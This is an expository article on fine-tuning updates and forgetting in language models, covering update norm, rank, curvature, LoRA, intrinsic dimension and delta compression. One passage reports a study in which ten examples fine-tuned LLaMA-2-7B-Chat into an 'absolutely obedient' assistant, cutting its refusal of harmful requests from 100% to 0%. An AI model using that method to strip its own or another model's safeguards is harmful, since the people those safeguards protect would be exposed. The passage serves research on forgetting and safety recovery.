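# Small and low-rank fine-tuning updates as an explanation of why pretrained knowledge survives

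## Fine-tuning updates and why a small one should spare old knowledge

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from a very broad corpus. Developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, write better code or learn one company's documents. The new data are nearly always narrower than the pretraining data, and the model's scores often fall on abilities that the new data do not exercise. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the fall is steep, and described it in small neural networks as early as 1989.

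Knowledge that fine-tuning seems to erase can often be recovered with little or no retraining. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model, on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. After ten passes over those examples, the share of harmful test requests it resisted had dropped from 100% to 0%. Ten passes over ten other examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, brought it back to about 99%. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, report a similar recovery for facts, without retraining. They trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion weights, on new facts until it failed on many old ones. When they then subtracted a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, most of the lost facts returned.

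One explanation for why pretrained knowledge survives fine-tuning is that fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, or only along a few directions, and so leaves most of what the model has stored in place. An update can have either of these properties without the other.

### The update as a matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. In the base model (the pretrained model before the fine-tuning under study), each matrix W₀ multiplies a vector x, part of the model's internal description of the text so far, to produce the vector W₀x. Fine-tuning replaces W₀ with a new matrix W. The update is the difference, ΔW = W − W₀, so the tuned layer outputs W₀x + ΔWx. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

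To see what an update does, researchers usually take its singular value decomposition (SVD), as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, do when they compare tuned matrices with their base versions. The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by a strength σᵢ, and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. The input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions uᵢ. The strengths σᵢ are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest.

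The singular values give two measures of the update's size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared entries, and it measures the total change. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁, and it measures the most the matrix can stretch any input of length one.

The rank of an update is the number of its singular values above zero. Ordinary training leaves almost none of them at exactly zero, so plain rank is not very informative for a full fine-tuning update. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which discounts weak directions. There are several versions, and a simple one divides the squared Frobenius norm by the squared spectral norm. Sixteen equally strong directions give 16, while one strong direction and thousands of faint ones give a number not far above 1.

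LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, imposes a low rank from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze W₀ and train two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

For a W₀ with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the update BA has rank at most r. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. Earlier work on intrinsic dimension had found that fine-tuning can succeed with very few trainable parameters, and Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the change in the weights also has a low rank.

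He, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that dividing by r in the factor α/r is meant to make the size of the update depend mainly on α, a constant the user picks, and not on the rank (many users now set α to 2r, which undoes the division). So r limits the number of directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move along them. Training a rank-1 adapter for long enough at a high learning rate produces a large update.

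### What counts as forgotten, and what as recoverable

Forgetting here means a measured drop in performance on something the base model could do, whatever the cause. Researchers measure different things under that name. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, mostly use the loss on pretraining text, or how much worse the tuned model predicts the kind of material it originally learned from. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, average three multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science: HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, measure individual facts. Each fact has a margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable of three wrong ones, and the model has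 forgotten the fact once its margin drops below zero.

All of these are measurements of outputs, and an output can go wrong in more than one way. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) splits the loss on an old task into the probability the model gives to the old answers as a group and its ability to tell those answers apart. In three model families that learned text-classification tasks one after another, the group's probability fell in every run, but the models usually got better at telling the old answers apart. A score based only on the right answer, measured over the whole vocabulary, can make this look like simple forgetting.

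In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They then continued training on sequences from which they had deleted half the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the deleted forms. But when a deleted form appeared in the input, the hidden state stayed almost identical to the one for a permitted synonym, and the models kept using the form to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. The grammar is a toy, but the researchers saw a similar lag in a transformer pretrained on bilingual text and then tuned on one of the two languages.

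Recoverable knowledge is knowledge that no longer shows in the outputs but returns after an intervention too small to teach it anew. That last condition is hard to establish. Ten refusals restored the safety of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but refusing is a simple habit, and ten examples might teach much of it to a model that never had it. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies gives much stronger evidence. They pretrained a model on 100,000 fictitious people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps and ended near 20%. At each checkpoint they retrained a copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so whatever the copy got right on the held-out half must have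 survived in the weights. The copy from step 150 scored close to 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. These scores required the whole answer to be correct, a stricter test than the one behind the 10% and 20% figures, which count only the answer's first token (the first word or word fragment).

Knowledge that such interventions do not bring back counts as overwritten. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on which interventions researchers have tried, and a failed recovery may only mean that the method was poor.

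Recovering old knowledge by subtracting the whole update does not show that the update spared it. Hu and colleagues point out that a user can get W₀ back from a merged LoRA model by subtracting BA, which makes it quick to switch between tasks. The same subtraction works for full fine-tuning if someone saved ΔW. It would work even if the update had replaced every weight with noise, because W − ΔW equals W₀ by definition, and the old knowledge would then come from the saved file. Subtracting only part of the update is more informative. If old facts return while most of ΔW is still in place, the remaining part had not destroyed them.

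### Small in size

The explanation contains three claims, about size, rank and curvature, and they rest on different mathematics. Size is the simplest. For every input x,

length of ΔWx ≤ (spectral norm of ΔW) × (length of x).

The length of ΔWx is at most the spectral norm of ΔW, its largest singular value, times the length of x. This follows from the SVD, because the squared length of ΔWx is the sum of σᵢ²(vᵢ·x)², and replacing every σᵢ with the largest cannot lower that sum. An update with spectral norm 0.01 therefore moves the layer's output by at most 1% of the input's length, whatever the data or training method.

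The inequality covers only one matrix, but a language model is a long chain of them, so a change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer. In a plain chain of 32 layers where each could enlarge the signal by 1%, the signal could grow by up to about 37% (1.01 to the 32nd power is about 1.37). Real networks may stay far below this worst case, but the guarantee for the whole model is much looser than the guarantee for one layer.

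Whether a given shift changes the model's answer to a factual question also depends on how far the correct answer was ahead of the alternatives. A shift that changes the answer when the lead is narrow can leave it unchanged when the lead is wide. The size of the weight change alone therefore doesn't determine whether an update is small enough to spare old knowledge, and the same update can preserve one fact while damaging another.

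A more basic problem is that the claim about size may be uninformative. Biderman and colleagues remark that a model that changes less will trivially forget less. An update of zero would preserve all the old knowledge, but the model would learn nothing new. To test the claim, a comparison has to hold the amount of new learning fixed and check whether the smaller update causes less forgetting.

### Low in rank

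A low-rank update has no effect on inputs perpendicular to all of its input directions. For such an input x, ΔWx is exactly zero, however large the update's singular values are. In LoRA, this happens whenever Ax = 0. With r = 16 and a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the inputs that meet this condition form a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions, so low rank appears to protect old knowledge.

This protection requires an old input to be exactly perpendicular to the update. *PLATE* (2026), a paper on adapters for models that learn tasks in sequence, proves that under approximate orthogonality, worst-case forgetting stays above a positive minimum as long as the permitted updates can change old outputs at all. The input also has to stay perpendicular at every layer. Once an update in layer 3 changes the signal, layer 4 no longer receives the vector that its own update would have left unchanged. Repeated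 fine-tuning also shrinks the protected space. He and colleagues list the standard inequality that the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so ten successive LoRA updates of rank 16, merged into the same matrix, can affect up to 160 directions.

In Zheng and colleagues' theoretical model, the update's outputs are perpendicular to every output the old matrix can produce. The update therefore shifts the old features but leaves them intact, and reversing the shift recovers them. This is a helpful idealization, but it can't hold literally for a square matrix of full rank, because the matrix's outputs already cover every direction and leave none for the update. Hu and colleagues note that the weight matrices in these networks typically do have full rank. Zheng and colleagues directly measured a weaker property, large angles between the weight changes from different stages of training,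 mainly in the bottom layers.

Shuttleworth and colleagues find that LoRA's low-rank updates often add strong singular directions to the tuned matrix that are unlike any in the base matrix. They call these directions intruder dimensions and link them to forgetting.

### Curvature

The third claim concerns the loss on old data as a function of all the weights at once. Write δ for the change in all of them, laid end to end as one long vector. Let g be the gradient of the old loss at the base model and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small enough δ,

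new loss − old loss ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, apply this to forgetting. If training on the old data has run until the loss is near a minimum, g is close to zero and the first term is negligible. The remaining term, ½δᵀHδ, is at most half the squared length of δ times the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the usual measure of sharpness. Watts and colleagues write ½δᵀHδ as half the squared distance moved times the curvature along the direction of movement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also starts from this expression, on the grounds that supervised fine-tuning makes only small changes to the weights.

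How much an update raises the old loss depends on both its length and the curvature along its direction. Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first direction and by 0.00005 along the second, a ten-thousandfold difference. Rank does not appear in the formula. A rank-one update is a vector δ like any other, and it may point in a steep direction or a flat one.

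The bound based on the largest eigenvalue is usually very loose. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that it is exact only when δ lines up with the direction of highest curvature, and in a space with millions of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any one direction. For a random δ, the average curvature matters more. But fine-tuning does not pick its direction at random, and the formula does not show whether gradients from new data tend towards directions of high or low curvature in the old loss.

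Results on small image networks support the idea. Training the first task to end in a wide, flat minimum reduced Mirzadeh and colleagues' measure of forgetting from 19.37 to 4.77, with the second task trained the same way in both cases. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports an apparent counterexample. It kept the first task fixed, and presumably its curvature too, while varying the second task. Only 12 of the 30 second tasks caused catastrophic forgetting, and the final loss on the first task ranged from 0.063 to 1.891. The paper concludes that curvature only partly explains forgetting. That seems right for sharpness as a single number, but it is less of a problem for the full expression, because that includes δ, which changes with the second task.

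The formula relies on two assumptions, and both are less secure for language models than the derivation suggests. One is that the gradient is near zero after pretraining. Pretraining reduces the average loss over an enormous corpus, and even if the gradient of that average is near zero, the gradient for a particular fact or old task may not be. The term gᵀδ then dominates for small changes, and it can have either sign. *A Step Towards Forgetting* argues that, to first order, the effect of an update on an old task is its projection onto that task's gradient, and that some contributions to the update protect the old behaviour while others harm it. Curvature may therefore predict the average loss on old text well but be of little use for predicting which facts the model loses.

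The other premise is that δ stays within the region where the expansion is accurate. Watts and colleagues concede that low curvature guarantees nothing outside that region. For LoRA fine-tuning of models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, Su and Zhang built a first-order approximation of how each fact's margin responds to small changes in the weights. Its predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998 on fresh test perturbations, but five predictions of actual forgetting that they based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, losing a single fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than the largest one at which they had validated the approximation. The facts in that model therefore withstood small changes, consistent with the size claim, and forgetting happened outside the range where the approximation had been validated.

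### Two updates of the same size

Three updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have the same size, a Frobenius norm of 1, but very different ranks. At one extreme, the update has rank 1 and changes the matrix in a single direction, ΔW = uvᵀ. At the other, every entry is an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1/4096. A rank-16 update with sixteen equal singular values of 1/4 lies in between.

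For any matrix ΔW, the average squared length of ΔWx over random inputs x of length one is the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by the number of input dimensions. Here that is 1/4096, so all three updates change the output for a random input by the same root-mean-square amount, 1/64.

The worst case is much larger for the single direction than for the random matrix. The single-direction update changes the output for the input v by 1, which is the full length of v. The random matrix can change the output for an input of length 1 by at most its largest singular value. A standard result puts that at about twice the square root of 4096, times the standard deviation of an entry, or 2 × 64/4096 = 1/32.

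| Update with Frobenius norm 1 | Change to a random unit input (root mean square) | Largest possible change | Effective rank | Input dimensions left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1/64 | 1 | 1 | 4,095 |
| Sixteen equal directions | 1/64 | 1/4 | 16 | 4,080 |
| Random and diffuse | 1/64 | about 1/32 | about 1,024 | 0 |

Low rank concentrates a change without shrinking it, so neither the diffuse update nor the concentrated one is gentler in general. The diffuse update shifts almost every input by about 1/64. The concentrated update shifts about two thirds of random inputs by less than that, but it causes large shifts in the few inputs that lie near v.

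For a single layer, this connects directly to curvature. Suppose the layer's old loss is half the squared error of its outputs, and W₀ minimizes it. Then the update raises the old loss by exactly half the average squared length of ΔWx over the old inputs. The curvature of the old loss therefore depends only on where the old inputs lie. If they point in all directions equally, each of the three updates raises the old loss by 1/8192, whatever its rank. If they cluster around certain directions, the increase depends on whether the update's input directions align with those. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, reach a compatible view from experiments, mostly on models of up to 46 million weights. They attribute forgetting to drift on the pretraining distribution and do not regard it as an unavoidable result of learning something new.

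Inputs seem to cluster inside a language model. For example, questions about where people were born have similar representations whoever the person is. Palit and colleagues build this clustering into a small model of factual memory. Each fact has a key, the vector the network uses to look it up, and every key combines one direction μ common to all facts with a part specific to that fact. A share s of each key's squared length lies along μ. When the network trains on a new fact, the gradient moves the internal state of each old fact in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the overlap is roughly s for every pair. If the new facts also pull towards similar answers, all the old states move along one shared direction.

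If v in the one-direction update above coincides with μ and s is a quarter, every old key of length one has a component of 1/2 along v. The update then shifts every old output by 1/2, which is 32 times the figure for random inputs. A diffuse update of the same Frobenius norm could not move any of them by more than about 1/32. Low rank gives no protection here, because the update uses the one direction that all the old facts share. But it shifts every old output in the same way, so the differences between the facts remain, and subtracting that one direction is enough to undo the damage.

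## Tuning RoBERTa through 200 parameters

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a very small change owes much to an experiment on RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked how a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a task from a few thousand examples without special precautions against overfitting. They found that a pretrained model needs very few degrees of freedom to learn the task. By training about 200 numbers, they brought RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, to 90% of the performance it reaches on a paraphrase task when all its weights are tuned.

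### Measuring intrinsic dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. The problem has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, the weights can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a requirement. Only the other ten directions matter, so the intrinsic dimension, defined as the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions, is 10.

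Nobody can count the constraints on a neural network like this, so Li and colleagues estimate them by training inside random slices of the weight space:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the vector of all D starting weights, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. Both stay frozen. z is a short vector of d numbers that starts at zero. Training adjusts only z, but changing z moves every weight in the network. The researchers repeat the training with longer and longer z and record the shortest length that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They chose 90% because a 100% threshold gave erratic values, sometimes nearly as high as D.

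The method relies on how flat surfaces in random positions intersect. In three-dimensional space, two random lines almost always miss each other, while a random line and a random plane almost always meet. In general, a random d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional space meets a flat set of solutions once d plus the dimension of that set reaches D. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random slice meets the solution set with probability one.

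Li and colleagues started from random weights, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues set θ₀ to the pretrained weights. This makes z = 0 the base model and d the number of trainable parameters a task needs on top of pretraining.

Doing this with an ordinary random matrix would take a lot of memory and computation. For RoBERTa-Large and d = 1,000, P would take 1.42 terabytes of memory. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, which imitates a dense random matrix with a series of fast operations. It flips the signs of the entries at random, mixes them with a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones called a Hadamard matrix, shuffles them, multiplies each by a random number and mixes them again. The computer never has to store P, and the amount of computation grows as D log d instead of D times d. Li and colleagues found that one pass through the projection took 0.79 seconds for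 60 million weights, with d at 1% of that. They estimated that the dense version, which did not fit in memory, would take 4,399 seconds.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a variant in which each layer i has its own trainable scale λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

The scales count towards d, so with m layers only d − m numbers remain for z. But they let training change the layers that matter for a task more than the others.

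### What they found

The main tests used two sets of sentence pairs. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs, labeled by whether they are paraphrases, and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions, labeled by whether they ask the same thing. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with a small search over learning rates for each value. The table below includes BERT, the older model on which RoBERTa builds.

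| Model | MRPC, scaled by layer | MRPC, plain | QQP, scaled by layer | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

These values are upper estimates, since a better-chosen slice might need fewer dimensions. But the 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds, because it is 90% of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. A fully tuned RoBERTa-Large scores 90.9% on MRPC in the results that Hu and colleagues quote, which would put the threshold at about 82%. Roughly two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always predicts "paraphrase" gets about 67%. By these figures, tuning 207 parameters gives around three fifths of the improvement over that baseline that full fine-tuning gives.

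To find out why the values were low, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, even though pretraining never used data from those tasks. Harder tasks needed more dimensions throughout. ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool models, stayed above Yelp Polarity, where the task is to judge whether a review is positive. The researchers interpret d as the length of the shortest description of a task, given what the model has already learned. On that interpretation, pretraining makes the descriptions of ordinary tasks shorter.

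Larger pretrained models also needed fewer dimensions for MRPC. The comparison mixes families with different training methods, including BERT, BART and T5, because the researchers lacked the resources to pretrain one family at many sizes. Still, the result contrasts with what Li and colleagues found in networks trained from random weights. Across 20 networks that classified handwritten digits, the number of weights varied 24-fold, but the intrinsic dimension varied only 1.33-fold. This suggests that larger pretrained models need fewer dimensions because of what they have learned, not simply because they have more weights.

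The paper also gives a bound on overfitting. With high probability,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + a constant × √(d/m),

where m is the number of training examples. If 207 numbers at fixed precision specify the tuned model, there are only so many models that training could have produced, and it is unlikely that one of them fits thousands of examples by luck. For MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24. Putting all 355 million weights in place of d gives about 310, which is useless as a bound on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The constant is unspecified, so 0.24 is not itself a guarantee.

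### Does the result show that old knowledge survives?

Aghajanyan and colleagues scored each tuned model on the task it had just learned. They did not measure whether pretrained knowledge survived, or claim that it did. Inferring from their results that it survived takes several further steps, some of which look weak.

The experiment shows that a solution exists in a random low-dimensional slice, but full fine-tuning can end elsewhere. The researchers state that their bound covers only models trained through the projection. They also say nobody had proved that ordinary gradient descent stays in such a small space, although they thought experiments seemed to suggest it does.

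A low intrinsic dimension mostly reflects how far the set of solutions extends, and some of those solutions may be far from the base model. Araya and colleagues prove that any bounded set of solutions has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full number of weights, however simple the task. In their small networks, keeping only the solutions with the smallest weights raises the intrinsic dimension to this maximum. Practical measurements are less extreme because they accept approximate solutions, but they still don't measure how far a solution is from the base model.

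Restricting training to a few random directions can make the update longer. Araya and colleagues' simplest example has one constraint, that the weights sum to 1. The shortest correction is along the direction that changes the sum. With 1,000 weights, a random direction overlaps with that one by about 1/√1000, or 3%, so an update along the random direction must be roughly 30 times as long to have the same effect. The extra movement doesn't help with the new task, and it changes weights that old abilities may depend on. A real network has far more directions and a less regular loss, so the factor will differ, but training only a few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights.

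Low intrinsic dimension makes it plausible that some solution to the new task preserves the old knowledge. Suppose that keeping every old ability puts k constraints on the model's D weights and the new task adds about 200. If the constraints are linear and consistent, the model can satisfy them all, with at least D − k − 200 directions left free. But nobody knows k, and nothing directs gradient descent on the new data toward such a solution.

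The small number of parameters also limits how much an update can add, but not how much damage it can do. Training a single number can ruin a model if it moves the weights far enough along a random direction. This damage would be reversible, because the base weights can be recovered from the tuned weights, apart from rounding errors, using only the trained numbers, the random seed and the recipe for the projection. The 207 numbers for MRPC fit in less than a kilobyte, which is too small to hold what RoBERTa knows about English. Whatever the tuned model can no longer do must therefore still be stored in its weights in some form. The same argument does not work for a saved full update, which is large enough to hold the old knowledge itself.

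Knowledge forgotten during training through a few parameters is therefore recoverable in principle, even when the model's outputs are badly damaged. Extending this conclusion to full fine-tuning would require evidence that its update has a similarly short description, and the RoBERTa experiment provides none.

### From few parameters to low rank

Hu and colleagues drew on both intrinsic-dimension papers when they guessed that the change in each weight matrix has a low rank. They were right to present this as a hypothesis, because it does not follow from the earlier result.

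Each column of P is a direction in the space of all weights. Cutting a column into pieces shaped like the model's weight matrices gives matrices of effectively independent random numbers. In RoBERTa-Large, a typical one is 1,024 by 1,024, with rank 1,024 and an effective rank of about 256 by the ratio of squared norms. Changing a single trainable number therefore makes a full-rank change to every weight matrix. A low-rank update can also have many trainable numbers. LoRA at rank 1, applied to two matrices in each of the 96 layers of GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI built in 2020, trains 4.7 million.

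Hu and colleagues supported the hypothesis with their own experiments. They adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices, which help determine what each position in a text draws from the others. At rank 1, accuracy was 73.4% on WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, and 91.3% on MultiNLI, a test of inference between sentences. The scores were 73.5% and 91.4% at rank 64, and 73.8% and 89.5% with full fine-tuning. When they adapted only the query matrices, accuracy on WikiSQL was 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4.

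Hu and colleagues also compared the directions learned in separate runs. The strongest direction at rank 8 overlapped substantially with the strongest at rank 64, but most of the others did not, and they suspected that the rest were largely noise from training. This is decent evidence that one or a few directions account for most of the improvement on these tasks. But all the updates compared came from LoRA, so like the RoBERTa result, they show that a restricted solution exists, not what rank unrestricted training would produce. Hu and colleagues also did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For a task in a different language from the pretraining text, they thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

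Later methods treat the number of parameters and the rank as separate choices. VeRA, as He and colleagues describe it, freezes random matrices that all layers share and trains only vectors that rescale them, which allows a higher rank than ordinary LoRA with fewer trainable parameters. Other variants raise the rank by multiplying an update entry by entry with the base matrix, or by merging a series of low-rank updates. In more than 3,000 runs on language and image tasks, He and colleagues found that LoRA with well-chosen settings matched or beat most of the 20 variants they tested. Extra rank seems to have been of limited use on those tasks, which fits Hu and colleagues' guess better than it fits the geometry of random projections.

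### Reasoning with 13 parameters

The most extreme recent result comes from training models to reason. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. They used reinforcement learning (RL): the model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those whose final answer is correct. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the update

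ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the strongest singular directions of the base matrix and the Pᵢ are small fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share. In the main experiments the researchers kept two singular directions per matrix, so the update to any matrix has rank 2 at most. Unlike the RoBERTa projection, TinyLoRA therefore makes updates that are low in rank as well as few in parameters, and it confines them to directions in which the base model already acts strongly.

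Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper gives a different baseline for the same untrained model in a second experiment, which trained on harder problems. That baseline, taken from another group's work, is 88.2% on GSM8K. In the second experiment, training 13 parameters gave 91.8% and full fine-tuning gave 91.7%. By these figures, the untrained model already exceeds 90% of the fully tuned score, so the intrinsic dimension of GSM8K would be zero by the standard of the RoBERTa experiment.

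The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more informative: it rose from 40.3 before training to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Thirteen parameters thus produced about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 produced 87%. The share of the improvement is a stricter measure than the share of the final score.

The trend with model size also held within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, where larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to reach 95% of their fully tuned performance. This is closer to the clean comparison that Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to make. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the knowledge needed to solve the problems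 is already in the weights and that training mostly changes the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. The mathematical knowledge, at least, almost has to be there already, because 26 bytes can hold so little.

The result is much weaker evidence about everything else the model knew. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and did not check whether the tuned models had lost facts, languages or other skills. The result shows that the new behaviour draws on old knowledge, so that knowledge must still work, but an update that leaves arithmetic intact could still damage recall of history.

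These tiny updates have also brought the bound on overfitting back into use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees for models trained by RL, on the grounds that ordinary LoRA still has too many parameters for such a bound to be informative. As in 2020, the guarantees depend on training through the compressed form.

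Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, did much worse than RL at this scale. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL does to reach the same performance. They hypothesize that SFT makes the model absorb every detail of the written solutions, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. The comparison covers only mathematics.

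Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in their early work. Their network needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits, but 190,000 to memorize random labels for the same 50,000 training images, or 3.8 per label. Arbitrary facts are more like random labels than like a new style of answering, so training on thousands of invented biographies, as Zheng and colleagues did, should need far more than a few hundred parameters. Neither the RoBERTa nor the GSM8K experiment tested this kind of training.

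## How large, how high in rank and where the weight changes are

The RoBERTa and GSM8K experiments restricted the update in advance. Comparing the models that developers publish before and after tuning shows what unrestricted training does. In ordinary instruction tuning, the update is usually only a few percent of the size of the base weights, as the explanation claims, but its rank is usually high, which does not fit the claim that updates are low-rank. The location of the changes is harder to measure, and researchers disagree about which directions in the weights hold the old knowledge.

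### A few percent of the base weights

One simple measure of an update's relative size is the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by that of W₀. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports this ratio for eight families of open models, comparing each base model with the version its developer tuned to follow instructions. The average ratio was below 0.05 in six of the eight. It was 0.006 for Mistral v0.3, 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.110 and 0.156 for Llama 3.2. Although the changes were small, they affected all 291 weight arrays in Llama-3.1-8B and all but two of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B.

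The paper links the high values for Llama 3.2 to heavier use of RL from human feedback, but this is a guess, because released models differ in many ways at once. Model size could be part of the reason, since Qwen models with under a billion weights changed three to four times as much as those with three billion or more, and the Llama 3.2 text models are small too.

Some researchers instead report the cosine between the base and fine-tuned weights, which can make an update look smaller than it is. A cosine of 0.99 still allows an update 14% as large as the base weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found cosines of at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and for the three post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B. For specialist models, which had trained on far more data, the cosine was between 0.20 and 0.60. A cosine of 0.60 implies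 an update at least 80% as large as the base weights, and a cosine of 0.20 implies one at least 98% as large. Small updates are therefore typical of ordinary instruction tuning, but not of continued training in general.

The changes to individual weights are about what these ratios suggest. *ZipLLM* (2025) subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from three of its tuned versions, and each time the differences were small and followed a bell curve around zero. The differences were much larger when it subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from Mistral models, which have a different pretraining history.

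Averaging each weight's proportional change makes the updates look larger. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports averages of 12.6% to 26.1% for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights after full fine-tuning on GSM8K, although at most 31% of the weights had moved by more than a millionth. Weights near zero probably account for much of this, because even a tiny shift is large in proportion to them. The Frobenius ratio gives these weights little influence and is the better guide to how much an update changes a matrix's output. For random inputs, an update with a ratio of 0.05 changes the output by 5% of its usual length (comparing root mean squares).

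### Throwing away most of an update

Companies that serve many tuned versions of one model can save memory by storing the base model once, plus a compressed update for each version. If each of K updates is compressed to a fraction ρ of its original size, the total is 1 + ρK times the size of one model, according to *D-QRELO* (2026). With updates stored at one bit per weight instead of sixteen, ten versions would take the space of about 1.6 full models rather than ten.

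Fine-tuning updates tolerate compression surprisingly well. *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) describes the early methods. GPT-Zip (2023) rounded each entry of the update to two bits and then deleted 95% of the entries. BitDelta (2024) keeps only the sign of each entry, which takes one bit, and multiplies all the signs in a matrix by one trained number. *Skill Weaving* (2026) describes the loss of fidelity as acceptable.

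The arithmetic suggests that a tuned model can keep working after a further change comparable in size to ΔW, so successful compression doesn't prove that updates are tiny. If the entries of ΔW follow a bell curve, replacing them with their signs times the best single scale leaves an error about 60% as large as ΔW itself. BitDelta in effect adds a second, scattered update of that size, and the model keeps working. DARE, another method from 2023, deletes entries at random and scales up the rest to keep the expected total the same. If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the others by ten, and the Frobenius norm of the update grows by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). The compressed model is then further from the base model than the original tuned model was.

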